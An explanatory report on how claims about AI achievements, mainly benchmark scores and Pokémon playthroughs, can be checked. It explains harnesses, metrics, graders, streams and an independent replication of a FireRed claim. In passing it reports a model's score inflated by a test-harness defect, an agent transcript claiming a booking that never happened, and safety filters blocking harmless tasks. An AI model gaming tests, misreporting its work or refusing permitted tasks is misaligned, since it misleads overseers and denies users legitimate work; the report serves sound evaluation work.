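# Can claims about what an AI model has achieved be checked? Reproducibility and third-party verification of reported AI results

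## What a reported AI result consists of, and what it means to check one

A reported AI result is a claim that an AI system did something specific, such as finishing a game, answering a certain share of the questions in a test, or proving a theorem. Most such claims come from the company that built the system, and outsiders often have little to check them against. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a role-playing game that takes a person about 25 hours to finish, from screenshots alone. Anthropic published a short time-lapse video of the playthrough. As the blogger qingze noted in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, it did not publish the program that connected the model to the game, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

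The claim may be true, but a reader who wants to know what Fable 5 can do has to take several separate things on trust.

### From a task to a published number

A test score rests on just as many choices as a playthrough, though it looks simpler because it is only a number. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests other companies' models, lists a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Fable 5's successor.

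Terminal-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Its tasks are technical jobs done at the command line, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from source code. Benchmarks are influential in AI. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the "deep learning revolution" to one 2012 result on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

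The tester first picks a model, which is the trained network, and has to state which version it is. The tester then chooses the settings. For example, Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 at maximum reasoning effort and capped each output at 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and more effort generally raises both the scores and the cost.

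A model on its own only takes in text or images and puts out text. To type commands or press buttons, it needs a harness (often called a scaffold), the software that feeds it inputs, gives it tools, manages its memory and carries out its actions. On long tasks, the harness also has to summarise or discard earlier steps, because the model can take in only a limited amount at once. The harness's design can change a score more than a new model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, where it scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own.

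Someone also decides when the model must stop, in steps, hours or dollars, and a tight limit turns a slow success into a failure. And someone decides how many runs to make, a run being one attempt at a task or at the whole benchmark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes two ways of counting. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

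pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a model succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (pass@3) is about 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is about 42%. A chart could correctly show the same model at 98%, 75% or 42%, depending on the metric.

After the run, a grader decides whether the attempt solved the task. The grader can be a program, a person or a model, and it can look at the transcript (the step-by-step record of inputs, visible reasoning, actions and results) or at the state of the world afterwards. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's transcript ends with the message that the flight is booked, but the airline's database holds no reservation, so a grader that looked only at the transcript could wrongly pass the attempt. Graders can also wrongly fail an attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 was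 marked as failing one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer did.

Even then the tester has to decide what to count. Fable 5.1 came with safety filters that blocked some harmless tasks, so Vals AI let two older Claude models step in when that happened. They did so on 23 of 267 tasks. Counting those 23 as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a loss of 16 successes, so the other seven had presumably failed anyway. The lower figure is closer to what Fable 5.1 solved by itself, but it also penalises the model for tasks it might have solved if the filters had not blocked them. Testers sometimes leave tasks out altogether. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in another coding benchmark when it tested two of its models, because of trouble with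 the infrastructure.

Others can dispute Vals AI's choices because it stated them. Many published scores come without some of these choices. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks testers to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting, and to keep full logs. The network warns that without the settings, later readers may not be able to interpret the logs at all.

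### Reproduction, replication, verification

Reproduction means getting the same result with the original code, settings and model. Replication means testing the same claim with a new setup, built independently using a description of the original. Verification is broader and covers any check, by someone other than the claimant, of whether a result is true as stated.

Reproducing the Pokémon result would require Anthropic's own harness, which is not public. The blogger qingze wrote a new harness to match Anthropic's description and ran Fable 5 in it. This was a replication, though only of the game's opening. Watching an uncut recording of the original playthrough would be verification, and would not require running anything.

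Other people use these words differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main scholarly society in computing, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM announced that it was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match the rest of science. It did not change the badges it had already awarded, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 certifies what a "Results Reproduced" badge certifies today. The vocabulary of AI testing is still unsettled too. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. When a blog post or press release announces that someone has "verified" or "replicated" a result, it is safest to look at what that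 person actually did.

### Four questions about any claim

Behind a phrase like "the model beat the game" there are four separate questions:

- Did the run happen as described? The model reached the end, under the stated conditions, without help that the claimant failed to mention.
- Would it happen again? One success could be the best of fifty attempts.
- What produced it? The credit may belong to the model, to the harness, to a person who stepped in, or to a fault in the test.
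- What ability does it show? A high score on a mathematics test might come from skill at mathematics, or from having seen the answers.

Researchers call the last of these construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines the construct validity of language model benchmarks.

A run can be real and repeatable even when the obvious explanation for its result is wrong. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from an Anthropic engineer in which a newer model scored higher than its predecessor on a test that involved database queries. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. Once the engineer fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared. Rerunning the original test would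 probably have reproduced the gain, but it would have been mostly wrong to conclude that the newer model was simply better at the work.

The Pokémon claim raises a different doubt, because the game is more than twenty years old and a model trained on internet text may have learned the route from walkthroughs. Testers call it contamination when the training data includes test questions, answers or walkthroughs. Even if the model really did play through the game from screenshots, the playthrough could show less about its ability to navigate an unfamiliar world than a viewer of the video would suppose.

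### What a claimant can release

How many of these questions an outsider can answer depends on what the claimant hands over. Roughly from least to most checkable:

1. A statement gives outsiders something definite to dispute, and puts the claimant's reputation behind it.
2. An edited video adds pictures of the system at work, although the editor picks the pictures.
3. A live stream adds the failures and the dull stretches. Viewers of Claude Plays Pokémon, on which an earlier Claude model played *Pokémon Red*, saw it fail to finish across multiple runs, as Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes.
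4. Full transcripts add what the model received and wrote at each step, so that readers can look for hints, human help or memorised answers.
5. Harness code adds the exact tools, memory and instructions, and lets other people start a run of their own.
6. Open weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, add a copy of the model that anyone with the hardware can run without asking permission.
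7. A machine-checkable proof adds certainty about the result itself, because a computer program checks every step of the argument and it no longer matters who or what wrote it.

Each of these has gaps. michaelyliu6 writes in *Claude Plays Pokemon* that, to their knowledge, the stream never showed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model received throughout the game. A transcript comes from the claimant, who could have altered it or chosen it from many others. Open weights let people test whether a feat is repeatable, but they don't prove that a particular run took place.

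Even a proof that can be checked verifies only part of a reported result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. Anyone with the file could confirm that the proof is sound, but could not tell from it whether the job took 30 hours or how much the engineers helped.

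### Why closed models are harder to check

In ordinary software research, an outsider can often download the program and data, run them on a desktop machine and compare the output. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls this reproducibility, which it defines as getting the same result with the author's own artifacts (the code, data and other files behind a study). With a closed model, the most important artifact, the model itself, stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders send it requests through an interface (an API) and get answers back. Anyone can read qingze's published harness code, but they can rerun it only as long as Anthropic keeps serving Fable 5.

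The developer also controls what happens between the request and the answer. When Fable 5 came out, independent testers found that it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's coding harness recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who looked only at the answers could easily miss it. Some testers also held back their private questions because Anthropic had begun to store all prompts for 30 days, and such questions are useful only while they stay private.

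Open models have hidden faults of this kind too. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, the scores differed. In one case the reasoning-effort setting did not reach the model correctly, so the model did equally well at "low" and "high". A tester who suspects such a fault can run a private copy of an open model and compare the results, but can't do this with a closed model.

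Some outside testers get more access than the public, on terms that the developer agrees to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. It used API access to an early snapshot and information that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed these terms, and its judgement is still much stronger evidence than the developer's word alone, but it could do the check only with Anthropic's permission.

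Closed models also change quickly. Fable 5, the model in the Pokémon claim, appeared in June 2026. Fable 5.1 was available by 1 September, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Developers eventually withdraw old versions, and after that nobody outside the company can rerun the original test. A success with a newer version would not show whether the older one could do the same.

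Checking a result can also be expensive. Rerunning a multiple-choice test is cheap, but a long task can take thousands of steps, and each step costs money. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a single evaluation on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, cost $20,700 for Claude Opus 5 and $25,100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester needs several runs to learn whether a result would happen again, and five at the lower price would cost more than $100,000. Pokémon is cheaper, but qingze still estimated that a complete playthrough would cost a low four-figure sum in dollars, and stopped at $73.50 with one of the game's eight gym badges won.

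## AI systems that finished Pokémon games, and the public record behind each claim

Pokémon has become a customary way to show off a new model, and it has also given outsiders the most to examine. Since February 2025, Claude, Gemini and GPT models have played the games in public, often for weeks at a time. Most of the announced victories happened on a live stream, the exception being Fable 5's.

*Pokémon Red* and *Blue* are nearly identical games from the 1990s, and *FireRed* is a 2004 remake of *Red*. In each, the player walks around a map of square tiles, catches and trains creatures, wins eight gym badges, and crosses a cave called Victory Road to reach the final battles. The games don't require quick reactions, so a language model can play one screenshot at a time. Models have struggled with things most children can do, such as identifying walls and detecting when they are stuck.

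### The streamed runs of *Red* and *Blue*

BGR's *Claude AI playing Pokemon Red might be your next Twitch obsession* (26 February 2025) reported that a channel called ClaudePlaysPokemon had appeared on the streaming site Twitch. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, built the harness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model to play.

Claude 3.7 never finished *Pokémon Red*. According to *Research Notes*, an anonymous hobbyist's account of running several models on the game, it once spent 69 hours in Mt. Moon, an early cave. Later it entered the cave, got lost and dug its way back to the start more than 100 times. A company announcement would probably have left out these failures, but they are some of the most useful evidence of what the model could do in 2025.

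Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* in May 2025, on a stream run by the developer Joel Zhang. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* described the supporting tools, which included grids drawn over the screenshots, regular memory updates and extra copies of the model with specialised jobs. One copy planned routes and another solved boulder-pushing puzzles. Without these tools, the system would have played much worse.

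On the About page of Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), Zhang also acknowledged intervening occasionally in the first run to improve the model's general decision-making. He said he gave no hints for particular places, except to tell Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, which he attributed to a bug. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) gives Gemini's playing time as about 406 hours. That figure may be from a later run than the one in May, since Zhang refers to a "first run" that took place while he was still developing the harness.

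GPT-5 completed *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps in August 2025, on the GPT_Plays_Pokemon channel. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that no earlier model had come close.

Claude first finished *Red* in May 2026, with Opus 4.7, and viewers could follow the earlier failures. Opus 4.5 needed about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office building full of corridors, and another 50,000 to get through it, largely because it ignored a key card on the floor. A later mansion took it 112,000 more. It finally got stuck in Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and got through.

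Viewers still disagreed about the cause. Some thought the earlier models could not see the switches. Others had read Opus 4.6's reasoning on the stream and concluded that it saw the switches but dismissed them as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig, a move earlier Claude models had used to escape from caves when they got confused, which undid their progress on the puzzles. One finished run is not enough to tell how much that mattered.

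### *FireRed* from screenshots alone

In its announcement of Fable 5 a month later, Anthropic wrote that earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with extra tools, but "Fable 5 beat FireRed with a minimal, vision-only harness". According to the caption of the accompanying video, the model had "no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information".

People who build these systems use "vision-only" loosely. When qingze studied nine open-source Pokémon harnesses, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and some described as showing it only the screen also copied its coordinates into the prompt every turn. Anthropic's caption is more precise because it rules out such help. If someone published the harness and it contained a map, the claim would be plainly false.

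But nobody outside Anthropic can look. The Anthropic video lasts 52 seconds. Even if Fable 5 had played as fast as a person does, each second of it would stand for about half an hour of the game. Besides the cost, the number of steps and the number of attempts, Anthropic left out:

- the harness code, the instructions in the prompt and any definition of "minimal";
- how the model kept track of earlier events;
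- whether the game paused while the model was thinking;
- whether anyone restarted the game, reloaded a saved position or changed the harness along the way;
- a transcript or an uncut recording.

As of early November 2026, the wording and video on Anthropic's page had not changed. Anthropic does not appear to have released the harness, a full recording or a step count anywhere else. The closest thing to an outside check is still qingze's partial replication.

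OpenAI has made almost the same claim with a better record behind it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a July post about a different test, mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *FireRed* with a vision-only harness, as streamed by GPT_Plays_Pokemon. OpenAI gives no step count or transcript for the run, but people could watch it. Clad3815's *gpt-play-pokemon-firered* (2026) provides public code for an earlier GPT harness for the same game, but it was last updated in February, months before OpenAI's post, so it may differ a good deal from what GPT-5.6 Sol used.

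The OpenAI run makes Anthropic's claim more believable. If a rival's model could finish the same game under similar conditions within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the best models of mid-2026 were capable of it. But OpenAI's run is not evidence about the run in Anthropic's video.

| Run | What the harness added to the screenshots | Stream | Full transcript | Harness code | Step count | Number of attempts |
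|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red*, from February 2025 (unfinished) | Location, party data and walkable tiles; navigation tool; knowledge base; critic model | Yes | None known | Simplified starter version | About 215,000 actions in one run by April 2025 | Several, on stream |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, May 2025 | Object positions and tile data; text map; helpers for routes and puzzles | Yes | None known | Yes | Over 100,000 actions | Visible on stream |
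| GPT-5, *Red*, August 2025 | Location, party data, money and tile colours; notepad; map built by the model | Yes | None known | None known | 6,470 | Visible on stream |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red*, May 2026 | Much as for Claude 3.7, without the critic; zoom tool; stored screenshots | Yes | None known | Starter version and a partial list of changes | Logged by viewers | Visible on stream, as were earlier models' failures |
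| Claude Fable 5, *FireRed*, June 2026 | No game data or maps, according to Anthropic; memory system not described | No (52-second video) | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, *FireRed*, by July 2026 | "Vision-only", according to OpenAI; no further description | Yes | None known | Earlier version only | Not in OpenAI's post | Not in OpenAI's post |

Viewers could read Claude's reasoning on screen as it played, but a complete, searchable file is more useful.

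### What the harnesses supplied

The models play on an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. A harness can read game data from the emulator's memory, such as the character's position, which tiles are walls, and how much health each creature has left. It then passes this data to the model as text, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the picture.

Text from the harness can make the picture almost irrelevant. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) reports Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini played about as well without seeing the screen. Gemini was poor at reading the game's blocky lettering, and the harness's text gave it enough information to play. Beating *Blue* was therefore not a sign of good vision, though someone who heard about it might reasonably have thought so.

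The Claude and Gemini harnesses both gave the model extra information about the game, but Gemini's gave more. Julian Bradshaw compared them in April 2025 in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* Gemini was further into the game after about 68,000 actions than Claude was after about 215,000, but its screenshots carried more detailed labels, and it also received a text version of a map of its surroundings. Both models were bad at reading the screen, so this helped where they needed it most. Bradshaw argued that Pokémon would be a good test of language models only if they could manage mostly without specialised tools.

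Zhang also warned viewers, on his stream's About page, not to treat it as a benchmark. He had thought Claude's framework had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools, so his stream is a bad basis for ranking the two models.

The obvious remedy is to run different models in the same harness. *Research Notes*, written by a hobbyist, did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, starting from a simplified harness that Hershey had made public. All three models needed a coloured overlay marking the tiles they could walk on, and without it they tried to walk through walls. They also needed a label, read from the game's memory, naming the town they were in. Without the label, they made up a location and acted on it. Even with it, their output sometimes included arguments that the label must be wrong, until the prompt included a firm instruction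 to trust it.

Under these more equal conditions, the hobbyist was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. Gemini might have led on the streams only because Claude could not tell one tree that blocks the way forward from other trees. Others later credited Gemini's memory instead, because it seemed to have learned the tree's location from walkthroughs. The comparison was informal, with few runs at about $30 per 2,000 steps, and the hobbyist kept adjusting the prompts. It still gives good reason to doubt that the streams showed Gemini to be the stronger model.

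Zhang gradually took the aids away in later runs, and by spring 2026 Gemini had finished *Blue* without the ready-made map or the specialised helpers, though it could still write its own programs to plan routes. Zhang was using newer Gemini models by then, so this does not settle how much the original harness contributed in 2025. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits the stream's victories in *Blue* and two other Pokémon games to a harness that a person kept refining as the work went on. The harness is now public under an open-source licence, according to Gitpedia's *Continual harness*, so other people can examine what Gemini had to work with.

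### What a stream proves

A stream is good evidence that a run took place. A faker would have to produce hundreds of hours of consistent play, with matching reasoning, in front of viewers who know the game well and discuss odd moves. Splicing two attempts together or loading a better saved position would show up as a jump in the party's levels or the character's location. Streams also make it harder to hide help. On his page, for example, Zhang answers viewers who had heard that he frequently assisted Gemini and asked whether that was cheating.

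The audience sees the game and whatever else the streamer chooses to display, which may not include the full prompt, the model's settings or the code. These can change from one day to the next, and Claude's harness changed often. Early versions included a second copy of Claude that acted as a critic and tried to get the player unstuck. Hershey had removed this by the time of Opus 4.7, along with some hints about what things on the screen looked like. According to qingze, he also gave Opus 4.7 two new tools, one to zoom in on part of the screen and one to store screenshots for later. Some of these changes helped the model and others made its task harder. Nobody has run the older models in the newest harness because each run takes so long, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 came from the harness.

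Direct observations help more here than the totals. Opus 4.7 could spot the switches in Victory Road without using the zoom tool, so the tool probably didn't make the difference.

Step counts are a worse measure, because a step usually means one decision by the model, and how much happens in a step depends on the harness. The same walk down a twelve-tile corridor takes twelve steps if the model presses one button per step, three if it can press four buttons at a time, and one if it has a navigation tool.

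Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue longer sequences of buttons than its predecessors could, and press A repeatedly to get through conversations and menus, which lowered its step count. At least one close follower of the stream suspected that Opus 4.7 would have needed more button presses than Opus 4.6, though the older model might have used the same freedom to make mistakes faster. Step counts are also hard to compare between companies. GPT-5's 6,470 steps would be about a fifteenfold improvement on Gemini's 100,000 or more actions if the two units were the same, but Karten and colleagues point out that the projects' "steps", "actions" and "turns" have no shared definition.

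In all the streams examined, the game was also paused while the model computed its next move, so a model could take minutes over each move without adding to its step count.

A stream also shows only what the streamer chooses to broadcast, so viewers could not count any attempts made in private beforehand.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

The most thorough attempt to turn Pokémon playing into a proper test is the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition that ran from July 2025 until NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, that December. More than 100 teams took part across its two tracks. The organisers wanted to standardise the game, the information available to players and the scoring so that results from different groups would be comparable.

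In the battling track, AI systems fight each other with teams of Pokémon and do no exploring. The organisers run the matches on their own server, so they have a record of every result and nobody has to take an entrant's word for a win. In the practice period, a team could create unlimited usernames and so start afresh after a bad streak. To prevent this in the qualifying round, the organisers wiped the leaderboard and allowed one username per team. Their main rating required at least 250 battles, and the finals were best-of-99 matches.

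The organisers had also built some of the leading battling systems, which they entered as opponents. They barred their own entries from prizes and kept several of the strongest systems private during the competition, so that a team could not qualify just by slightly improving a published system.

The speedrunning track is closer to the streams. An AI system plays *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones along the way. The harness may use the screen image and some basic data, such as the levels and health of the player's creatures, but the standard interface does not reveal the state of puzzles or the positions of moving obstacles. Scores depend first on the share of milestones reached, then on time, then on the number of actions. The clock keeps running while the system computes its next move, so slow models are penalized, unlike on the streams.

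Checking is weaker here than in the battles. In the version that remains open after the competition, researchers run the test on their own machines, using a standard emulator and the shared milestones. This lets others repeat a result, but someone would still have to rerun the system or go through its logs to confirm that a submitted time is genuine.

Of the 22 teams with valid speedrunning entries, six reached the end. The winner, Heatz, took 40 minutes and 13 seconds, against 18 minutes for the fastest human the organisers used as a reference and about 82 minutes for an average player. Heatz had a language model break the route into small goals and write a program for each, then trained neural networks to imitate those programs and improved the networks by trial and error. Those networks played the game, whereas in Claude's Pokémon runs on Twitch the language model itself plays. The runner-up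 used no language model. The best entry in which a language model played the game itself took about 89 minutes.

The ranking also depends on the measure. A team called Deepest came fifth by time, at just over two hours, but used only 649 actions, compared with Heatz's 1,608. Each batch of button presses the system sends counts as one action, whatever its size, so some of the old ambiguity about steps remains.

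Since every team built its own system, these results are weak evidence of which underlying model is best. To compare models directly, the organisers ran five of them in one harness of their own. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed every milestone, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. A single run of Claude could have taken any time in that range, and most of the famous playthroughs are single runs.

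When the organisers gave models little or no harness, the models made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations. General-purpose coding harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, also failed to keep the models progressing, although the same models succeeded with the organisers' own harness. Karten and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that models needed a harness to make any progress.

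Three months later, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had finished a game with a "minimal" harness. This doesn't contradict the earlier test, because Fable 5 is newer than any model in it and a minimal harness may still include the notes and summaries that the bare models lacked. The game may also have paused while Fable 5 was thinking. But if the claim means what most readers would assume, it describes a very large improvement in a short time. Readers would need the missing details about memory and pausing to judge how large.

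Language models also fared worse in the battling contest, where the top teams all used systems trained specifically for the game or programs that search through possible moves. In the finals, PA-Agent won 50–28 under the rules of the first-generation games, and FoulPlay won 50–14 under ninth-generation rules. Teams that had built on the organisers' published systems took 13 of the 16 places in the finals.

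*SpeedrunBench* (October 2026), a newer test, avoids the problem with steps by counting frames, the individual images that the game draws. The game draws them at a fixed rate, so the count doesn't depend on how many buttons the harness lets the model press at once. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to win the first badge in *Blue*, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435, or roughly 11 minutes of play. A fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck near the beginning. If the test had recorded only whether each model won the badge, the first three would have scored the same, although Claude Opus 5 was almost three times as fast as Grok 4.6.

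## An independent replication of the Pokémon FireRed claim

Fable 5's *FireRed* playthrough has the least public documentation of the well-known Pokémon runs, and only one person appears to have tested it by running the model again. In July 2026, Qingze Hu (who blogs as qingze) wrote a new harness based on Anthropic's description and started Fable 5 on a new game, in which it won the first gym badge. Hu then published the code, the full log and every screenshot the model saw, which makes this run much easier to check than the original.

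### How Hu rebuilt the harness

Most of the nine open-source harnesses that Hu had studied give the model more than the screen. One sends no screenshots and relies instead on the emulator's memory and text-recognition software. The one harness that sends only screenshots has no way of keeping notes, and its runs stop at 100 turns.

Hu's own harness is about 800 lines of Python. A turn works like this:

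1. The harness waits for the picture to stop changing, takes one screenshot, doubles its size and sends it to the model along with the model's own notes.
2. The model chooses a short sequence of button presses. It can also rewrite its notes.
3. The harness presses the buttons, and the next turn begins.

After every 20 turns, the model writes a summary of what has happened, and the harness deletes the older messages and screenshots, leaving only the summary and the notes. The model gets no map, coordinates, route planner or walkthrough, and the harness aborts the run if a turn's message contains anything besides the screenshot and its accompanying text.

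Hu had to guess at some of this, because Anthropic has not said how Fable 5 kept track of such a long game. Hu worked out a likely design from Anthropic's video caption, David Hershey's released starter code, and an Anthropic article on harnesses that describes summaries and note files. Where Anthropic gave no details, Hu tried to choose the harder option, so that a success would still count if the guess was wrong. A failure would have been much weaker evidence, because Hu's code could have caused it. The game was a Chinese fan translation because that was the copy Hu had, and its blocky characters should have made the text harder to read.

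Hu writes that the run used one of the harder options, in which the game runs in real time and never pauses while the model is thinking, but this is doubtful. The session lasted 6 hours 45 minutes, yet by Hu's account the in-game clock moved only about 19 minutes. The prompt also stated that the game advances only when the model acts. The game most likely stood still between actions, as it did on the streams.

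Another weakness, which Hu noticed later, was that the prompt told the model to write down its location, its objective, its team and what it had learned. *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* calls this a form of scaffolding too, and describes replacing it with a nearly blank page. A checklist for notes helps much less than a map. But if Hu could overlook help in a harness this bare, the harness that Anthropic's announcement called "minimal" could also have given the model quite a lot of help.

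### The first badge

Fable 5 had its first Pokémon by turn 72 and had finished its first errand by turn 278. It beat the trainers in Viridian Forest, the first maze-like area, by turn 679, but didn't reach the next city until turn 1,381. It won the badge at turn 1,785, by which point the run had cost $65.40. When the run reached Hu's limit of 2,000 turns, the model was on Route 3, on the way to the Mt. Moon cave.

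Those turn numbers are approximate because Hu took each one from the first mention of the event in the log. Elsewhere in the post, the model is already on Route 3 at turn 1,725, sixty turns before the turn listed for the badge in the table. Anyone who needs the exact turn can look it up in the public log.

The run confirms that Fable 5 can play the opening of *FireRed* from screenshots and notes. This was the surprising part of Anthropic's claim, given how badly earlier models did without help. Hu writes that every word of the claim is true, but the run earned only one of the game's eight badges, which isn't enough to establish that.

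Hu compares the run with an older test to show how large the improvement was. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) gave models raw screenshots of ten games from the 1990s, with a short description of the goal and controls. The best models completed 0.48% of the material on average, all from reaching one checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*. GPT-4o got further than any other model in *Pokémon Crystal*, scoring 0.9% for obtaining its first Pokémon, but then had trouble leaving the laboratory where it got it.

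Fable 5 is clearly better than those models, but the two sets of numbers are not comparable. VideoGameBench stopped a run once it had spent $30, or about 2,000 steps, without reaching a new checkpoint. In *Crystal*, the first checkpoint is the first Pokémon and the second is the first gym. With the same checkpoints and spending limit in *FireRed*, Fable 5's run would have ended in or near Viridian Forest, with a score of about 1%. The *Crystal* prompt also wrongly told the models that they were starting in Pallet Town, where *Red* and *FireRed* begin.

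### From one badge to a finished game

Hu concluded that finishing the game was a question of budget rather than capability, and estimated that it would take "tens of thousands of turns". The post's own figures give a different answer. A person needs about 25 hours for *FireRed*, or 1,500 minutes, and 2,000 turns moved the in-game clock about 19 minutes:

1,500 ÷ 19 ≈ 79

79 × 2,000 turns ≈ 158,000 turns

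79 × $73.50 ≈ $5,800

In a later post, *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu estimates that the same run covered about 10% of the main story. At that rate, the whole game would take 20,000 turns and cost $735, about an eighth as much.

The lower figure, Hu's 10%, is probably the better measure of Fable 5's pace. It is based on how long a person would need to reach the same point, which is roughly two and a half to three hours. The higher estimate compares Fable 5's 19 minutes with a person's 25 hours, which include time spent reading, thinking and standing still. If the game was paused while Fable 5 was thinking, its 19 minutes include almost none of that time, so the two times don't measure the same thing. If the game ran in real time, the 19 minutes must be wrong, and the higher estimate still has no basis.

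Both estimates assume that the rest of the game goes as fast as the beginning, and Hu acknowledges that it might not. The pace was uneven even in this run, which took about 700 turns to get from the last trainer in the forest to the next city. The run also stopped just short of Mt. Moon, where Claude 3.7 had wandered for days. In 2025, a harness builder quoted in *Research Notes* guessed that getting Claude through the cave might take 50,000 steps and $1,500, twice the lower estimate for the entire game. Fable 5 is a much stronger model and might get through without difficulty.

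Some evidence suggests that the pace can hold up for longer. In August Hu ran Fable 5 on *Pokémon Sapphire*, a game set in a different region, again in Chinese and for 2,000 turns. Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model won the first badge at around turn 1,110, for $50.23, and ended the run facing the second gym leader, at a total cost of $93.87. By then Hu had rewritten the instructions for notes and removed the advice to press only a few buttons at a time, and credits these changes for the faster progress.

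The difference between $735 and $5,800 matters to a hobbyist but hardly to Anthropic. The bigger problem for the conclusion about budget is that extra turns help only if the model eventually gets past whatever is blocking it. Opus 4.6 stayed in Victory Road for months, and it is not clear that more money would have got it out. The streamed GPT-5.6 Sol run is better evidence that a model of this generation can reach the end of *FireRed*, though it used a different model and harness.

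### What the model already knew

Hu had been ready to publish the run as a straightforward success, but first read through the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after taking its first Pokémon, the model wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It planned to then walk north to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219.

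This is strong evidence of memorised knowledge. The name of the parcel had not appeared on the screen, in the prompt or in any earlier note, so it must have come from training. The model also wrote "Viridian" 304 times and "Pewter" 210 times while reading a screen that gave both names in Chinese. This evidence does not depend on trusting the model's account of its own thinking. The reasoning in the log is a summary supplied through Anthropic's interface, and it may not reflect how the model actually reached a decision.

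The prompt included an instruction not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon games and to trust only the screen and the model's own notes. Hu doubts that any instruction could remove this knowledge, because a model needs some of it even to recognise a dialogue box. In Hu's reading, Fable 5 followed the rule in a narrow sense, treating what it remembered as a guess and checking it against the screen, but it never had to work out where to go next.

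The same pattern appeared in *Sapphire*. Before entering a wood, the model predicted the fight and the rescue that would happen there. Before fighting the first gym leader, it wrote down what would follow the badge, including a robbery, a letter to deliver and a boat trip. The model called the game *Ruby* throughout its notes. *Ruby* is the companion version, with a different gang of villains, and the model hedged by writing "Team Aqua/Magma" without checking which version it was playing.

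Other game tests have had the same problem. *OmniGameArena* (2026) reports that a model shown screenshots from existing game benchmarks could generally recognise the games and describe their rules from memory.

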